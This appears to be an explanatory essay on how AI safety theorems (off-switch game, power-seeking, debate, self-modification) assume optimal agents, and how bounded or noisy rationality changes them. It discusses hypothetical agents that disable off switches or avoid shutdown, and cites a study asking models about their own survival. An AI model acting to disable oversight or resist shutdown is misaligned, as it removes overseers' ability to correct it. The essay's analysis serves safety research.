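# Safety designs that assume optimal agents, and what changes when agents are imperfect

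## What acting optimally means, and where safety theory assumes it

An optimal agent is an idealised decision-maker that always takes the best available action, given its goal and beliefs. Many theorems in AI safety are about such agents. Some are reassuring, such as the result that a suitably designed robot will let a person switch it off, and others are worrying, such as the result that avoiding shutdown serves most goals. Real machines choose less well. A proof about optimal agents shows which action is best, but an imperfect agent's behaviour also depends on how much better that action is than the alternatives, and the difference may be very small.

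### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a chess program. Theorists describe its goal with a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number that is higher for better outcomes. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, it judges the action by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An agent acts optimally when it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which yields a utility of 8 for certain, or a shortcut, which yields 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so an optimal robot takes it, even though the delivery fails one time in ten.

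The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up expected utility theory in the slogan "Choose the act with the highest expected utility". People use the theory as a norm for how one should decide and, in classical economics, as a description of how people do decide. Safety researchers rely on the descriptive use when they predict what a capable machine will do by assuming that it maximises expected utility. Philosophers contest even the norm, and a companion entry (2022) lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Most of the safety results do not address these disputes.

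An agent that acts many times over needs a policy, a rule that fixes what it does, or with what probability, in every situation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a standard formal version. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history. A belief assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the history and the chosen action, and the policy picks the next action from the history. Utility arrives as a number u between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent adds these numbers up with a discount:

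total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future utility counts. Utility that arrives fifty steps from now counts for about half a percent of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 61 percent when γ = 0.99. An agent's total discounted utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility, given the agent's goal and beliefs. There may be several optimal policies, since two actions can tie. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected utility is at most a small number ε below that of the best available policy.

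### Why theorists assume it

Assuming optimality is attractive mainly because it makes behaviour predictable from goals. Given an agent's utility function, beliefs and options, the assumption determines what the agent will do, except when its best options tie. Theorists do not need to know its program, training or hardware, so they can analyse machines that do not exist yet. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They conceded that even superhuman learned policies "are rarely optimal", but pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, aims to push policies towards optimality. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but their theorems do not cover this conjecture about where the technology is heading.

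Another argument is that people must know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before they can solve it with a limited amount. The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves. No real computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what the task involved. The article also lists two drawbacks of this approach. Mistakes survive longer because nobody can run the code, and a theorist can simplify away what made the problem hard.

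Philosophers have a parallel debate about ideal reasoners, reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. Defenders compare ideal reasoners to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics, which are a simple starting point and a standard that real agents can approximate. Critics reply that physicists later add friction to their models, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Safety theorists have modelled some imperfections, but often only those of the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human who makes mistakes and a robot that makes none. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise models the human as boundedly rational, meaning that they behave rationally within limited cognitive abilities.

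Several well-known results assume that agents act optimally. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what a rational human wants never does worse, in expectation, by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to rewrite itself is harmless for an agent that chooses optimally, foresees the effects of rewriting and judges the future by its present utility function. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems debating optimally before a much weaker judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a very broad class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

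Errors may make an agent less safe by breaking a guarantee that it will defer to people, but they may also make it safer by keeping it from resisting shutdown when resistance would serve its goal. The warning that optimal agents tend to seek power now depends less on optimality, because Turner and Tadepalli (2022) derived similar tendencies for a wider range of decision-makers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

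### Four ways of falling short

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for decision-making within the limits of an organism's information and computing capacity. The term covers quite different kinds of faults. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calls perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge "probably unattainable in any complex environment" and distinguishes four ways agents can fall short of them.

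An agent may choose badly. The delivery robot has the right goal and the right probabilities, but its planner stops early and it takes the main road. Tětek and colleagues call such an agent an ε-optimizer, where ε is the most expected utility a choice can lose.

The agent may have wrong beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes the shortcut has a seven in ten chance of success, the shortcut looks worth 7 and the main road 8, so the main road is the correct choice given that belief. Here ε is an upper bound on the error in the probability the agent assigns to any set of next observations.

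The agent's goal may be slightly wrong, for example because its designers gave too little weight to broken parcels. Then ε is the largest gap, over all histories, between the utility the agent assigns and the correct utility.

An agent may also discount future rewards incorrectly. Tětek and colleagues focus on agents that are too impatient, because long-term planning is hard and a designer may settle for a shorter time horizon than people want.

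Lost utility alone does not show whether an agent's knowledge or its choices were at fault. An agent that misjudges the value of every policy by at most ε can lose up to 2ε, because it may overrate a poor policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Small errors per step can add up to large errors in value, and how fast they do so depends on the kind of error. If γ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most 100, and an error of 0.01 in its utility function loses it at most 2. For an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, the formula that Tětek and colleagues derived gives an upper limit of 99.5 on the loss, and they showed that the loss in some environments is within a factor of two of that limit. Belief errors can do this much damage because each step brings up to a one percent chance that the world departs from what the agent expects, and the chance that it has not departed after a hundred steps can be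 as low as 37 percent.

Impatience can be just as harmful. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It must choose between a utility of 1 at each of the next seven steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven steps with a utility of 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

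An agent with wrong beliefs, a wrong goal or a wrong discount factor can still act optimally by its own standards. A theorem about optimal agents then still applies to it, provided the theorist uses the agent's mistaken beliefs and goals instead of the correct ones. But when an agent chooses badly, its beliefs and goals no longer determine what it does, so they are not enough to predict its behaviour. Tětek and colleagues found that only errors of choice can grow worse as an agent modifies itself.

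### Nearly optimal utility, far from optimal behaviour

Suppose that leaving an off switch alone is worth 10 to an agent and disabling it is worth 9.9. An optimal agent always leaves the switch alone. An agent that is 0.1-optimal may disable it every time and still get 99 percent of the available utility. The two agents are almost the same by average score, the measure that most machine learning uses, but a person may never be able to switch off the second one.

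Whether ε-optimality guarantees the safe action depends on the margin, which is the difference in expected utility between the safe action and the best unsafe one, as the agent sees it. Here the margin is 0.1. An agent that does not randomise and is ε-optimal in this situation must take the safe action if the margin is larger than ε. If the margin is ε or smaller, ε-optimality guarantees nothing about the switch. An ε-optimal agent that randomises can take the unsafe action with a probability of up to ε divided by the margin, so even with a margin of 10 and an ε of 0.1, it could fail one time in a hundred.

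An ε-optimal agent is free to choose in any manner within its allowance. A more specific model is the noisily rational agent, also called Boltzmann-rational, which chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(utility / temperature). The temperature, β in the off-switch paper, is the amount of noise: at zero the agent always picks the best option, and as β grows its choices approach coin flips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this model for their fallible human. For any agent with one safe and one unsafe option, the same rule gives

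probability of the unsafe action = 1 / (1 + exp(margin / β)).

| Margin | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The agent's choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of margin to temperature, so multiplying every utility and the temperature by ten leaves them unchanged. In the example with the switch, an agent at temperature 1 disables it nearly half the time but loses, on average, less than 0.05 from the utility of 10 it could have had. The average loss in a choice between two options never exceeds about 0.28β, however large the margin is. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent takes the unsafe action.

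The two models also differ in their worst cases. An agent that is 0.1-optimal in every situation never makes a choice that loses more than 0.1 in expected utility. A noisily rational agent can make a ruinous choice, though the probability of a choice shrinks exponentially as its expected loss grows. Tětek and colleagues warned that their analysis assumes a strict cap on errors, and that the results would be quite different for agents whose errors are negligible on average but vary a great deal.

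Even a wide margin gives little protection when an evaluator measures optimality over a whole run and the dangerous situation is rare. Suppose someone reaches for the switch in one run out of a thousand, and disabling it then lowers the agent's utility by 5. An agent that disables the switch every time this happens loses only 0.005 of expected utility per run, so it still counts as 0.01-optimal.

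## Why no real agent can act optimally all the time

Better engineering can reduce an agent's errors but cannot eliminate them. Some problems have no general solution that a computer could find, and others take too long to solve. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings also runs risks that no amount of computing power can remove. These limits mostly rule out guarantees of optimal behavior. An agent may well act optimally in an easy situation, but not in every situation it might meet.

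### Ideal learners that no computer can run

The best-known model of an ideal learning agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. It considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then calculates the reward each program would yield after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

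AIXI maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, but nobody could run it. It would have to run infinitely many programs, many of which never finish, and no general method can identify which ones. Researchers have built cruder versions that do run, and one had some success at a simplified Pac-Man.

A more modest goal is an agent that a computer can run and that becomes optimal over time. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of this goal. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its future reward and the best achievable from the same position shrinks to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy only has to close the gap on average, so it may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. They proved that no computable policy meets even the weak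 standard for the class of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate.

For any computable policy that chooses between two actions, up and down, we can construct an environment that runs the agent's own program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. Since a computer can run the policy, it can also run this environment, so the environment belongs to the class. The agent earns 0 at every step, while a policy that always took the other action would earn 1 at every step.

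This argument requires a predictable agent, so it does not cover agents that randomise. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a randomising program could meet the weak standard in all these environments, though they thought it unlikely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a randomising agent, Inq, that meets even the strong standard under ordinary discounting. But nobody could run Inq either, because it too keeps beliefs about every computable environment.

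The environment in the proof is also unusual, since it is about as complicated as the agent and works against it at every step. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that the world does not generally seem to be like that. For narrower classes of environments, such as deterministic ones with finitely many states, a computer can run their randomising algorithm.

### Planning takes too long

Suppose an agent already knows how its environment works and only has to plan. Theorists usually describe this problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between states with known probabilities, and a reward for each action in each state. If the agent always sees which state it is in, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

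Most agents see only part of their situation. A delivery robot does not know whether a van is blocking the next street until it turns the corner. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. The problem is in PSPACE, the same class as in the debate theorem, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

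Partial observation makes planning much harder because the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, an agent could have any of about 2.3 quadrillion histories within fifty steps, and a complete policy must specify an action for each.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not help in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the value of the best policy to within a fixed percentage. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

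They proved a similar result for agents without memory, whose actions depend only on what they see at the moment. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a planning problem. The puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". The environment goes through the clauses and shows the agent one variable at a time. The agent's action sets that variable to true or false, and because the agent has no memory, it must give the same answer every time the variable appears. It earns 20 if its answers satisfy every clause and 1 otherwise. An algorithm that always found a policy worth at least a tenth of the best possible reward would therefore solve the puzzle whenever a solution exists. No polynomial-time algorithm can do that unless P = NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial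 time. Lusena and colleagues showed that even finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is this hard.

Some planning problems are undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that one such problem is deciding whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability, even for an agent that observes nothing. The difficulty, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, is that a search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one that works if one exists, but may never end if none does.

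Discounting makes this less serious. If γ = 0.99 and the agent can earn up to 1 per step, everything after the first 459 steps adds less than 1 to a possible total of 100. A computer could in principle plan only those 459 steps and find a policy within 1 of the best possible total, though the search might take impractically long. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* therefore goes too far in calling even near-optimal solutions to discounted problems undecidable, at least if "near-optimal" means within a fixed amount of the best.

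Some of these limits are proved outright, and others depend on conjectures that most experts believe:

| Task | Limit | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming optimal on average in every deterministic computable environment | No deterministic program can do it | None |
| Deciding whether a plan of any length is likely enough to succeed, under partial observation | No algorithm always gives an answer | None |
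| Planning near-optimally with full observation, from a highly compressed description | No polynomial-time algorithm | None |
| Estimating the value of the best policy over a limited number of steps, under partial observation | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Finding a near-optimal memoryless policy, under partial observation | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |

A compressed description can make planning hard even when the agent sees everything, because a few rules about a hundred switches can describe 2^100 states. Lusena and colleagues showed that planning from such descriptions is at least as hard as any problem in the class EXP, and theorists have proved that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time solution.

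Conjectures about hardness can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about 3-SAT. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer steps once n is large enough. A day later, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that one of its internal Claude models had discovered.

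The planning limits in the table still hold, because none of them depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithms are faster than would be possible if the hypothesis were true, but they are still far slower than polynomial time, so they do not show that P = NP. They also do not speed up anything in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula larger than that.

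The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expected neither people nor machines to settle it in his lifetime. A month earlier, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

Whether P equals NP may matter less for real agents than it seems. As Computational Complexity points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, existing programs may do well on the problems people care about. Lusena and colleagues likewise stressed that fast planning algorithms come close to the best policy in many cases, though the theorems rule out a fast algorithm that does so reliably.

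### Learning can destroy the learner

An agent that does not know its environment has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that if an agent is guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

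The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's actual environment, which is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Without it, an agent might reach a state so good that it had no reason to try anything else.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps having the opportunity. Suppose it tried some course of action a hundred times, with poor results, and then never again. A computer could simulate another environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent can tell the two environments apart only by trying again. It is supposed to become optimal in both, so it must make that attempt, and the same reasoning applies after every later failure.

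Some of those courses of action may destroy the agent. If one of them has at least a 1 percent chance of doing so each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The agent can avoid this only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. For example, an autopilot that could not crash the plane would have little control over it.

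A destroyed agent can still count as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares its future reward with the best it could get from its present position. Suppose a robot has fallen down a shaft and will earn nothing from now on, whatever it does. No policy could do better from there, so the robot's behaviour counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter had noticed the same oddity and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

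AIXI avoids this because it is not asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring, which disproved Hutter's conjecture that it was asymptotically optimal in the weak sense. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simpler agent that works on the same principle. One of its actions always yields 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to this change never coming. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59 per step on average, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99 percent sure that the change will never come. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, even though the change might come at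 step 101.

This agent acts optimally by its own beliefs, yet it may miss half of the available reward forever. To be sure of eventually finding the best policy, a learner has to take every risk repeatedly, and it may never find that policy if it weighs the risks instead. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's caution reasonable and propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

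The theorem applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and people rule out many. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. An agent that starts with reliable knowledge about what is dangerous doesn't need to test those dangers, but it gives up the guarantee of becoming optimal in every environment, because that knowledge might be wrong.

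### Rationality within limits

Economists long modelled firms and consumers as perfectly rational, which let them prove theorems about markets. Simon proposed bounded rationality as an alternative and worked mainly on satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, then stopping. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian credit this work with describing how real decision-makers behave, but argue that it did not lead to a general account of how to design an agent with limited resources.

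One remedy, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good in 1971, is for a rational agent to maximise expected utility after accounting for the time and effort it spends deliberating. But the agent then has to work out how long to think, which also takes time and may be harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions. In chess, an exhaustive search like Shannon's will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. They therefore ask which program does best on a particular machine once delays count. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs

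best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

Each program that a machine can run has an expected utility across a set of environments, each with its own probability. This utility includes the effect of every delay. Because the machine's memory is finite, it can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest expected utility. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them would have the best expected score in tournament chess on that computer, though nobody knows which.

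An automated mail sorter shows how this standard differs from ordinary optimality. It must read each address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or the machine jams. Suppose it has three reading procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after exactly 10 seconds, the sorter should use the third procedure. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within those 10 seconds, the third procedure finishes in time only 30 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The second finishes in time half the time and has an expected value of 0.25, so the sorter should use it even though it is less accurate.

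Russell and Subramanian also considered an agent that has a fixed set of procedures and no deadline, but loses the same amount of value for every second it thinks. They proved that the best program for this agent runs the single procedure with the highest value after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

Every machine has at least one bounded-optimal program, but it may have no program that always takes the best action. Finding a bounded-optimal program may still be extremely hard, and Russell and Subramanian constructed them only for simple kinds of machines. Such a program has the best average performance over the environments in E, but it may do very badly in a rare one.

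### Would a capable agent make itself optimal?

Some theorists reply that these limits matter less as agents become more capable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would have reason to remove its own irrationality, because irrational choices waste resources it could use for its goals. The classic example is an agent with circular preferences, which would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C for A. After all three trades it has A again but less money, so by its own standards it would do better without the cycle. If this is right, theorems about optimal agents best describe the most capable agents, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

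An agent can be better than any human at a task without being optimal, because beating people only requires making fewer or smaller mistakes than they do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but later programs play far better than it did. The AI system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis solved a problem that had been open since 1999, yet Computational Complexity reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon followed with proofs intended to be simple.

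An agent can also be coherent without being optimal. Its choices are coherent if some utility function and set of beliefs would make all of them optimal. Removing circular preferences brings an agent closer to coherence, but the agent may still be bad at pursuing its actual goal. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the main road because its planner stops too early behaves like a robot that dislikes shortcuts. Its choices are coherent, but predicting them from its actual goal would give the wrong answer.

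Even full coherence is unrealistic for a real machine. A coherent agent assigns zero probability to every self-contradictory statement, and recognising such statements is as hard as solving 3-SAT. Current language models fall well short of coherence, since they often answer the same question differently on different attempts.

An agent that improves itself can at most become the best program for its hardware. It can then acquire more hardware, but its problems may grow too. Lattimore and Hutter observed that when an agent's environment is itself a learning agent, the two may enter an unlimited arms race in complexity. A capable AI system that deals mainly with other capable AI systems may therefore remain as far from optimal as it was before it acquired more hardware. More computing power also cannot replace observations that the agent could make only by risking its existence.

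Agents with large but limited abilities can also behave quite differently from ideal ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. If two players with unlimited abilities play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is for both to betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Such players can sustain a largely cooperative outcome even with many states, as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

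Omohundro's argument is most convincing where an agent has a lot to lose by choosing badly, because removing a serious mistake is worth the effort. It is much weaker where the options are close in value. Take the agent for which leaving an off switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9.9. Suppose a quick rule takes one second and leads it to disable the switch, a careful analysis takes five seconds and leads it to leave the switch alone, and each second used reduces the value by 0.05. The quick rule is worth 9.85 and the careful analysis 9.75, so the best program for this machine disables the switch every time. On a machine five times as fast, the careful analysis is better, at 9.95 against 9.89. But if disabling the switch were worth 9.99, the quick rule would be better even on the faster machine, and an agent that had improved itself as far as that machine allowed would still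 use it.

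## How often today's AI systems fall short, and in what way

Theory shows that some error is unavoidable, but how often today's AI systems err, and in what way, has to be measured. An agent's errors are random if it handles the same situation well on some attempts and badly on others, and systematic if it makes the same mistake every time. Both kinds lower its average score, but they call for different safeguards. Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer removes much of the random error but none of the systematic error, because every run gives the same wrong answer. Addressing systematic error requires a check that does not share the agent's weakness, or a change in the agent's training.

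Random errors become serious when an agent faces the same choice often and cannot undo its actions. An agent that disables an off switch at random one time in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred occasions. Another agent might disable the switch only in one unusual kind of situation, but do so every time. Testers may easily miss that situation, but once they find it they can predict the failure and try to correct it.

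### Succeeding half the time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

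The estimates for the best models are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an earlier METR estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long a person would need instead of timing someone.

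A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of its 27-hour tasks. If its chance of a fatal mistake were the same for every hour's worth of work, it would succeed at least 90 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours, and at least 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Even its successes may not be optimal, because a program can pass all its tests and still be much slower or clumsier than the best one.

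A time horizon also doesn't separate random from systematic error. Two models might have the same horizon even though one solves half of the 27-hour tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the other solves each task on half of its attempts. Trying again would help only the second model.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Today's best models still make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

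On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five best models averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure, and one weaker model scored 19 percent.

A model with a 98 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and errors that fall independently, would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 72 percent of the time. Yet even the lowest of the five best models scored 80.5 percent, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. The errors may still be partly random. Accuracy on a single try can't show whether they are, because a model that always fails 3 percent of the questions and a model that fails 6 percent of them half the time are both right 97 percent of the time.

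Questions that depend on visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. This suggests a systematic weakness, since extra reasoning does not help a model that has misread the image.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general. Individual human testers working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions (one from each family) correctly and typically taking about a minute per question.

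### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured directly how much of a model's error is random. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal at all. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

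error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where each total is a sum over all the questions. It is 0 if the model repeats exactly the same mistakes on every attempt, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues measured variance by asking one trained model the same question many times, rather than by comparing separately trained models as statisticians usually do. The model's answers varied because language models choose their words partly at random and, in some tests, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt.

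Their measure for programming tasks is the simplest to follow. A solution scores 1 for each automatic check it passes and 0 for each it fails, and the error is the average squared distance from a perfect score. Suppose three models each make 30 attempts at a task with two checks:

| Model | Passes check 1 | Passes check 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
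| A | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B have the same total error, but all of A's error is systematic. Model C makes far fewer mistakes than B but has a higher error-incoherence. On a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so variance divided by error is p. A model that becomes more reliable on such a check therefore becomes more "incoherent" on it. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of error, for which this exact equality does not hold.

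Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions and fixing bugs in real software. The researchers also asked the models about their attitudes to things like their own survival and changes to their goals. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

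The clearest result is that, in all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found about the same accuracy in both halves, but much higher error-incoherence in the longer half.

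Long reasoning does not seem to be harmful in itself. When Hägele and colleagues set the models to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason at length because it is unsure, which would make the length a symptom of the inconsistency rather than its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

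The results for model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. Larger models improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. This is the study's cleanest evidence that scale can raise error-incoherence, but the models were tiny and trained on only one simple task.

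When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of attempts, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error from 0.10 to 0.02, but further averaging cannot bring the error below 0.01. An agent acting in the world often cannot use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be repeated and averaged.

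### What random errors imply about risk

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They recommended giving relatively more attention to goals that developers specify badly, since a model may learn to pursue such a goal consistently.

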